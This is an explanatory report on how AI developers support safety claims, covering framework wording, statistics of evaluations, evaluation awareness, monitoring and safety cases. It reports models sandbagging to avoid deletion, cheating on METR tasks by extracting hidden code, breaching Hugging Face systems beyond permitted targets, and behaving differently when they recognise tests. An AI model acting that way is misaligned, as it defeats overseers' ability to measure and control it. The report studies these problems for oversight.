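When a developer compares a model with a threshold, its choice of words determines how much it has to prove.

| Wording | What the developer must show | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Does not reach" | The model lacks the ability, even when skilled testers try to bring it out | One demonstration of the ability |
| "Cannot rule out" | The evidence so far does not settle the matter | Proof that the developer already had evidence that settled it |
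| "Treated as reaching, as a precaution" | The safeguards for that threshold are in place | A missing safeguard |

A claim that a model "does not reach" a threshold is the hardest to support, because the developer has to show that something is absent. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required even more, allowing a model to go without stronger safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. By February 2026 the company had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but it conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

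Biology presents a similar problem. Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its CB-2 finding for Opus 5.5 depends partly on an earlier judgment about Mythos 5.1 that the company admitted was uncertain, so it would be fairer to say that Opus 5.5 "probably does not reach" CB-2.

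On 7 August 2026, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. Outsiders could hardly refute this, because it was a statement about what OpenAI knew. The announcement was useful because it came early and OpenAI attached actions to it. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and had begun to monitor every use of the model as an agent. An evaluator with access to the logs could check both. Without such actions, a company could keep stating indefinitely that it could not rule something out.

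On 1 September OpenAI went further and said it now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold. A positive finding is easier to support than a negative one because a demonstration counts as evidence. Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer, and had combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control of it. A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, but OpenAI judged that the evidence was enough, as its framework allows.

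OpenAI probably had little reason to exaggerate Astra's capabilities. A Critical rating brings stricter duties, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. But a reputation for building powerful models also attracts customers. In the same announcement, OpenAI claimed that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. That claim needed much more evidence, and the Critical rating did not support it because the rating described what Astra could do, not whether the safeguards would hold.

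A company can apply stricter safeguards as a precaution, before it has proved that a model needs them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help with weapons that called for them. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026.

A small calculation shows why this can be sensible. Let p be the chance that a model has reached a threshold, H the expected cost of the harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth having when

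p > C / H.

If the harm would cost 50 times as much as the safeguards, a developer should apply the safeguards once it thinks there is more than a 2% chance that the model has reached the threshold. But a 2% chance would not justify announcing that the model has reached the threshold.

But the public learns little about a model from a precaution. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. It found instead that its own doubts left it with "a weak external case".

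### Changing the standard

A developer writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

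Version 3.0 dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and said that it could not commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. It still promised to delay development in two situations, both of which involve models able to speed up research dramatically:

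- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

Both promises depend on what Anthropic believes about its competitors, and the company admits that it often won't have enough information to judge them. An outsider would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken either promise. Version 3.1 made it clearer that Anthropic may also pause whenever it sees fit, but doesn't require it to do so.

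Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. For the last reason, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. An executive told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

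Critics replied that Anthropic had betrayed people who believed the pledge. In a discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, commenters argued over a remark they attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, that he would probably feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever given the policy any credence. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But it conceded that it had been easy to think the company had bound itself.

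The defence is right about the small print, and admitting that a promise has become impractical is better than quietly breaking it. But Anthropic says it already recognised in 2023 that it would probably be unable to meet some of the later requirements alone, so it could have said more prominently then that the pledge depended on other companies and governments. A promise to pause is most informative when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage to its competitors.

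Smaller changes in wording can matter as much. In version 3.0, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert backing, and the damage had to be far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, in May, the model has had to replace the expert, but damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is enough. Critics who said that Anthropic had made the threshold harder to reach were right about the ability required, but the change also lowered the amount of damage required. A developer that rewrites a threshold could avoid much of this argument by reporting its next few models against both versions.

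Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated research twice since February. The threshold originally described a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic explained that this meant progress in what AI systems can do, not in researchers' productivity. In July, it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI. METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development by a factor of 1.9 therefore can't show whether a model has crossed the threshold. The estimate would have been stronger evidence if the threshold measured productivity.

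In its framework, OpenAI promised in 2025 that if a model reached Critical, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it was still promising a revision. It had paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August, but smaller-scale work continued. Two weeks after promising the revision, OpenAI declared Astra Critical and described the model's safeguards without mentioning a new version of the framework.

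OpenAI's promise was worded too loosely to be checked, because reasonable people could disagree about whether the company kept it. The answer depends on whether "cannot rule out" was enough to require a halt, and on whether safeguards described in blog posts amount to a Critical standard.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without adequate ones. It must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. Outsiders could easily check only the first of these conditions.

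### A promise without a date

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows what can happen when a promise sets no deadline. Google had signed the Seoul commitments, which call for public transparency about how companies assess and manage risk. On 25 March 2025 it opened the model to members of the public without publishing a model card (Google's term for a system card). Google said that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April and a fuller account, including the results on dangerous capabilities, at the end of the month.

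In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, organised the letter. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by UK AISI and other outside testers.

Google's answer addressed whether anyone had tested the model, but the parliamentarians had complained that the public couldn't see the results when the model came out. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so Google could plausibly say that it had kept to the wording. The parliamentarians had the stronger argument about the text's purpose, because people already using the model in early April had no published results to consult, and calling the release experimental did not change the risk to them.

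A better promise would be to publish the full safety results no later than the day anyone outside the company can first use the model, whatever the company calls the release. Checking it would mean comparing the date the results were published with the date outside access began.

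## Testing the model and working out what the results support

A developer that publishes its results promptly still has to show that they support its claim. The evidence can come from tests of what a model can do, tests of how it behaves, attacks on its safeguards, trials with people, and monitoring after release.

### Tests of ability

An ability test gives a model a task, such as answering expert questions about biology or finding a flaw in a program. If the model succeeds without cheating, it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded the task badly, allowed too little time or left out a tool it needed.

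The choice of questions alone can change a result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use by asking each model a few yes-or-no questions about each record. Questions that worked well for one model could do little better than guessing for another. Choosing the questions separately for each model raised the same models' scores by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer that reports a low score should therefore also report how hard it tried to raise it, including the tools, the number of attempts and the testers' skill.

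A model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a test by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deception in AI models. OpenAI's o3 model read in a hidden note that a high score would lead to deletion. It worked out the right answers to a chemistry test, then deliberately gave enough wrong ones to fail. One case doesn't show how often models sandbag, but it is a reason to put less weight on low scores in dangerous subjects, where a model might expect a high score to lead to restrictions.

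### One model, three scores

Scoring can matter as much as elicitation. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, could carry out long software tasks. METR estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, then works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. A model with an 11-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 11 hours. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the horizon does not measure how long the model can keep working.

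GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others it hid code in its early submissions to find out what the final tests would check. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
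| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for a customer who wants the work done properly. By that rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model can pass by any means. That matters for security, but passing this way is weak evidence that Sol could do seven weeks of real research, because stealing an answer may take minutes however long the honest work would take.

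Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which were already few. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. The interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, from under two working days to more than five working years, is so wide because little evidence remained.

A confidence interval covers chance variation under one scoring rule but doesn't account for uncertainty about which rule to use. The interval for the usual rule ends at 40 hours, below both of the other estimates. A developer that quoted "11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40" would therefore be claiming far more certainty than METR had. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

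METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks. OpenAI could properly claim that METR's time-horizon estimates ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on the scoring. It could also claim that METR judged Sol to be below the threshold, but not that the time-horizon test had shown this.

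### What a clean result proves

METR's test of ability also produced evidence about behaviour, since a model that cheats this often does not reliably keep to the rules. Behaviour tests measure misbehaviour directly by putting a model in a situation where it could misbehave and counting how often it does.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Tom's Hardware reported. Afterwards, OpenAI designed a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. Without the safeguards used in the released product, Sol did so 48% of the time. Astra did so in 0% of cases, OpenAI reported.

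How much a result of 0% proves depends on the number of trials. Let p be the true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

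At 95% confidence, 100 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 3%. A developer needs about 3,000 such trials to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to claim a rate below 1 in a million. Higher confidence requires more trials. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested language models on variations of school mathematics problems. Where a model made no mistakes at an evaluation size of one million, the paper reported an upper bound of 5.3 failures per million, rather than 3, because it used a confidence level above 95%.

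A single failure raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim of 1 in 1,000. If the developer fixes the fault, reruns the failed trial and reports no failures, the 3/n rule no longer applies, because it has fitted the model to the test. The developer needs to run a new set of trials and leave the earlier ones out of the count.

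The trials also have to be independent, and in practice they often aren't. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared models using 9,000 responses from each, but these came from only 90 prompts. Suppose a model had produced no failures. If all its responses were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1 in 3,000. If it always responded to a given prompt the same way, the 9,000 responses would count as only 90, and the bound would be 1 in 30.

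Most real cases fall in between. A standard formula from survey research estimates how many independent trials a clustered test is worth:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. With 100 runs per prompt and a correlation of only 0.1, 9,000 responses are worth about 826, and the bound is roughly 1 in 275. A test with no failures gives no way to estimate ρ, so the developer has to assume a value or, better, use more prompts and fewer repeats.

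Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. In the same comparison, the ratio between the models' failure rates depended on whether the definition included gibberish or a response that failed to refuse. A developer that has already seen the results can choose the definition that makes its model look better.

### From thousands of trials to billions of messages

Even a very low failure rate can produce many failures, because the expected number is the failure rate multiplied by the volume of use. ChatGPT users were sending more than 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. At that rate, they would send 12 billion prompts in about five days, and one failure per million would mean about 12,000 failures.

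If 3,000 trials produce no failures, they support a claim that the failure rate is "below 1 in 1,000", but that would still allow up to 12 million failures in the same five days. How much this matters depends on the type of failure, since 12 million rude replies would embarrass a company, but just 12 working plans for a biological weapon could be a catastrophe.

The calculation must also use the volume of messages that the failure rate applies to. If only 1 message in 10,000 asks for anything dangerous, the relevant volume is 1.2 million, and a failure rate of one per million among those requests gives about one failure. A developer should therefore say whether its rate applies to all messages or only to dangerous requests. A test of only dangerous requests will usually give a much higher rate than ordinary traffic, so quoting the ordinary rate can hide how the model responds to someone who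 means harm.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate the risk of rare failures without running millions of trials. A small test can miss failures that appear after release, even when its queries resemble real ones, because users send so many more. The method estimates how likely the model was to give a harmful response to each query, rather than recording only whether it gave one. These probabilities are often tiny, but the largest of them grow predictably with the number of queries, so a developer can extrapolate from a small test to a much larger number of users. This works only if the test queries resemble the real ones, so the forecast doesn't cover an attacker who invents a new kind of request.

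### When the model recognises the test

A test can also differ from real use in a way that the model detects. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on this after comparing an early and a late version of a model from an experimental training run. The run used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, to improve the model's abilities before any safety training. The researchers gave both versions alignment tests and read the reasoning each wrote as it worked. In one test, the model answered a survey in private and then had to give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which would deny it upgrades if the answers showed too much desire for power. The researchers checked whether the model had altered the copy.

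*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a follow-up by Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), describes the training run as part of o3's training. It reports that the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had not included such tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by a researcher at Apollo, described an experiment in which a model's good behaviour depended partly on its belief that it was being tested. The model broke rules covertly more often when the researchers removed the passages in which it reasoned about being tested, and less often when they inserted such passages. The effect was only partial, and Hobbhahn said that he did not fully know why.

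Later work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya complicates this. They studied a wider habit they call metagaming, in which the model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it, outside the story that the test presents. Metagaming became more common during the training run, but in several tests the model misbehaved about as often as before. Further training then had opposite effects on different tests. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a sandbagging test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

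Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the drop in the first test came from the model learning to behave well, which would be a success for safety training, or from the model no longer writing down its thoughts about being watched.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two further studies from that year. Knecht and colleagues found that models' saying they are in a test has little effect on what they do. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. The effect of test awareness probably varies between models and tests, so a developer has to measure it for the model it is making claims about.

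What models write is a poor guide to whether they recognise a test. When Li and colleagues asked 12 models directly, all could tell tests from real use better than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.89, which means that if it saw one record of a test and one of real use, it would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. O'Brien cites UK AISI's finding that the same model identified tests correctly 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor recognised slightly fewer tests but mentioned them in 11% of interactions.

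*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six smaller models that anyone can download. A simple detector could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it recognised a test. The detector's score for a prompt barely correlated with whether the model mentioned testing.

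A drop in how often models say they are being tested is ambiguous. According to Forkast, Apollo found such statements in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised just as many and mentioned it less often.

The 3/n rule can take account of awareness. Suppose, pessimistically, that runs in which the model recognises the test say nothing about real use, and that these make up a share a of all runs. The upper bound on the failure rate in real use becomes

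3 / (n(1 − a)).

If the model recognises 80% of tests, a developer needs about 15,000 clean trials to support a claimed failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, compared with 3,000 if it recognises none. If it recognises all of them, no number of trials is enough. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model had stated too often that it was being tested for the tests to be reliable. That was probably the right decision, and the public learned more from it than it would have from a clean score.

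Astra's score of 0% raises the same difficulty. In June, ten weeks before OpenAI released Astra, METR called it reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, as Astra later did, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

Astra's score of 0% could reflect a real improvement rather than concealment, because OpenAI had changed its training to improve alignment. Evidence from more realistic work can help distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding tool. Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. This supports a claim that Astra behaves better than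 Sol, but not that it never oversteps. A developer that quoted only the fall from 48% to 0% would exaggerate the improvement.

### Attacks on safeguards

O'Brien notes that a model's awareness of being tested matters less when testers attack its safeguards, because the results depend less on whether the model behaves differently under test. Testers look for jailbreaks and other ways round the refusals and filters. If they find none, they have shown only that people with their skill, time and access found none.

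The 3/n rule does not apply here, even after thousands of failed attacks. It holds only if future attempts resemble past ones, but attackers use what they learn from each failure to choose the next attempt. An attacker who finds a method can also share it with many people, who need no skill to use it. A developer should therefore describe the search. "Ten experienced testers, who knew how the filters worked, spent 400 hours and found no general jailbreak" is a better claim than "we blocked 99.9% of attacks".

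Percentages are especially misleading when an attacker can try again. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Closing the accounts of people who keep trying can reduce that risk, but the developer should then test the filter and the account closures together, and say in the claim that it tested them that way.

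For Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks that testers had found earlier and used automated attackers to look for new ones. Its own staff and outsiders also tried to jailbreak the model. The reruns can show that known jailbreaks no longer work, and they are easy to repeat whenever the model or its filters change. Only the search for new jailbreaks provides evidence about whether others exist.

### A trial with novices

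The tests described so far do not measure how much a model would help a person. A model might answer expert biology questions correctly and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Researchers call the help a model provides uplift, and a trial can measure it by giving some people access to AI and comparing them with others who have none.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind to that date. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models of the time, and the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on laboratory tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from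 its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much help they could give rather than how strong the safeguards were. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial does not support a claim by a developer that AI gives novices no help. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

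The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the success rate they actually saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that the models gave some help. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than of the others reached the step. An analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

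The models' help also seems to have been limited. People who used them more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for analysis, so the participants may not have known how to use the models well, and a more practised group might have gained more.

A developer could properly say, "In a trial using models from mid-2025, AI made no significant difference to how many novices completed the core tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate." To support the claim that AI had no important effect, the developer would have to decide in advance how large an increase would matter and show that the whole confidence interval lies below that size. If a 50% increase would matter, this trial could not rule it out.

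The trial is also weak evidence about newer models. Hong and colleagues warned against using it to estimate the worst a frontier model could do. They supplied a working laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and tested them separately, so the trial cannot show whether a novice could carry out a whole project. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background. A developer that wanted to argue in late 2026 that a new model stayed below that threshold would need a new trial or a good reason to think the new model helps no more than the old ones did.

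### Monitoring after release

Once a model is public, the developer can examine logs of real use, which show what people ask and what the model does and may contain billions of examples. This makes monitoring the best source of evidence about rare failures, but the evidence comes after people have begun to use the model, when the first serious failure may already have caused harm.

Monitoring also finds only the failures that the monitor can detect. If the monitor catches a share d of all failures, and the developer sees none in n independent uses, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(nd). With 3 million uses, the bound is one failure per million if the monitor catches every failure, two per million if it catches half, and 100 per million if it catches 1%. The developer has to estimate d by planting known failures and counting how many the monitor catches, and the estimate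 may be too high if real failures are less obvious than the planted ones.

False alarms make rare failures harder to find. Suppose failures occur once per million messages, and a monitor catches all of them but also flags 0.1% of harmless messages. In 12 billion messages, it would catch 12,000 failures and raise about 12 million false alarms, so only about 1 flag in 1,000 would be a real failure. A company that cannot review so many flags has to make the monitor less sensitive or check only a sample of the flags, and either choice lowers the share of failures it finds.

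Some published rates are therefore best read as minimums. Schoen and Nitishinskaya reported metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, counting only turns that a monitor flagged and a person confirmed. The figure excludes any metagaming that the monitor missed or the model did not write down.

Much of this monitoring relies on the reasoning that models write as they work. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A detection rate measured on the older model therefore cannot support a claim about Astra, and an absence of alarms is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was for the older model. According to Business Today, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that such monitoring may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it out.

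A developer can rely less on a model's written reasoning by also recording what the model does. If the model opens a file without permission or contacts an outside server, a log stored where the model cannot alter it will include the event, whatever the model wrote beforehand. Such logs are less useful for detecting harm that looks like ordinary work, such as a subtle error in code, and they cover only actions the model has already taken.

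## Arguing from the evidence to the claim

After testing, a developer may know how many tasks the model completed, how often its filters blocked attacks and what its logs recorded. None of these results alone shows that the model is safe to use. The argument that connects them to that claim is called a safety case, and Altman says OpenAI should have one before it trains or deploys a model.

### Practice in older industries

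Britain developed much of the method in response to accidents. It began licensing civil nuclear sites after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, and operators came to justify the safety of each plant in writing to government inspectors. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that offshore operators submit safety cases to a regulator, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992. The Ministry of Defence also adopted safety cases for its equipment, including aircraft. Its standard calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

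An operator following a rulebook only has to show that it obeyed the rules, but an operator making a safety case has to explain why its particular design is safe. This approach suits a new technology because nobody yet knows the right rules for it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed in 2024 that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that the systems do not pose unacceptable risk. But while a nuclear operator has to persuade an inspector who can refuse permission, an AI developer usually writes the case, judges it and decides what risk is unacceptable.

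### A small case

A safety case starts from a top claim. For the invented Model X 2.1, the top claim is that until 1 September customers cannot use the model to build working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws. The developer could divide this claim into four sub-claims, each with its own evidence.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can reach the model only through the safeguards | Attempts to get round them | A partner's product that connects to the unscreened model |
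| Refusals and screening stop everyone except persistent attackers | A search for jailbreaks by skilled testers | A jailbreak that works for anyone who copies it |
| Monitoring stops persistent attackers before they finish | Planted attackers, and the time taken to close their accounts | Attackers who split the work among many accounts |
| The developer will notice if a safeguard stops working | Unannounced drills in which staff switch one off | A safeguard that has been off for weeks without anyone noticing |

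The case also assumes, for example, that nobody steals the model's weights and that the testers were as skilled as real attackers. Safety engineers call the conditions in the last column defeaters. Listing them before the tests makes it harder for the developer to explain away a bad result.

If the four sub-claims are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is

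0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

To be 95% sure of the top claim, the developer would need to be about 98.7% sure of each sub-claim. These figures give the chance that the argument holds. Even if it fails, the model may do no harm, because attackers may make mistakes or choose other targets, so the developer needs a separate estimate of the harm.

Shared assumptions change the calculation. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that its testers were as skilled as real attackers. If they were, each sub-claim is 95% likely, and if they were not, each is only 50% likely. The chance that all four hold is then

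0.9 × 0.95⁴ + 0.1 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.74.

A developer that reported 81% would have left out its doubt about the testers. Each sub-claim has an overall 90.5% chance of being true. Multiplying these chances together gives 67%, which is too low because the sub-claims tend to fail together.

Shared assumptions weaken a safety case more when a developer counts on one argument to back up another. Suppose it argues both that the model lacks a dangerous ability and that the safeguards would contain it anyway, and either argument alone would be enough. If each is 80% likely to be right and they are independent, there is a 4% chance both are wrong. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the testers underestimated the model, and that both arguments would then fail. The chance that both are wrong rises to about 11%, even though each is still 80% likely to be right. A reviewer should therefore look early for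 anything that several parts of a case depend on.

### Which arguments are still available

Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen, in *Safety Cases* (2024), grouped the possible arguments for an AI system into four kinds:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried or someone misused it.
- **Control:** the model might be able to, but the measures around it would prevent it.
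- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause a catastrophe but will reliably behave as its developer intends.
- **Deference:** another AI system, which people have good reason to trust, judges the model safe.

UK AISI and its collaborators have outlined some of these arguments. Their 2024 template for an inability argument about cyberattacks begins by listing the ways a model could contribute to serious harm. For each one, the developer tests the model on tasks that stand in for the real attack and, if the model fails them, argues that it could not carry out the attack either. A reviewer can object that the list left out a kind of attack, that the tasks were harder than the real attack, or that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability.

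In 2025, UK AISI researchers and others sketched a control argument for an AI agent that works inside a company and might try to steal confidential data. A team of attackers builds a model to steal the data, and the developer measures how often it succeeds in a copy of the workplace. The argument holds only if the attackers' model is at least as good at stealing as the real one could be, the safeguards work as well in the real workplace as in the copy, and the developer extrapolates cautiously.

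Inability arguments are becoming harder to make for the most capable models. OpenAI has classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so it can no longer argue that the model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. Arguments from trustworthiness have to account for models that recognise when they are being tested, and arguments from deference raise the same problem for the AI system giving the advice. Developers therefore have to rely mostly on control arguments, which depend on safeguards that have to keep working every day. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises existing work on AI safety cases and argues for rethinking its foundations using established safety engineering.

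### How Anthropic arrives at "low"

Anthropic has published the most detailed arguments of this kind. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as a trial. They concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. They released the report with an internal review and one by METR.

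At the time, Anthropic's policy required such an argument only once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic was unsure how firmly it could rule this out for Claude Opus 4.6, so it wrote a report anyway. It again rated the risk very low, partly because it did not think Opus 4.6 could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. It raised its rating to "low" in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

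The August Risk Report described eight ways a misaligned model could lead to catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code and copying itself out of the company. Anthropic then considered different kinds of misalignment separately. It conceded that its models have some known misalignment, but argued that the expected harm is low and that it would probably catch the problem in time. It was less sure that it could contain severe misalignment affecting everything a model does, so it relied mainly on arguing that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

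Much of the argument depends on the assumption that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade Anthropic's oversight. Anthropic has not observed severe misalignment, but that is good evidence only if a model could not hide it. If the assumption is false, several sub-claims weaken at once.

Anthropic rates many of the factors in words rather than numbers. Three factors rated "low" multiply to 1 in 1,000 if "low" means 1 in 10, but to 1 in a million if it means 1 in 100. So a reader who thinks the risk is 1 in 10,000 cannot tell whether Anthropic would agree.

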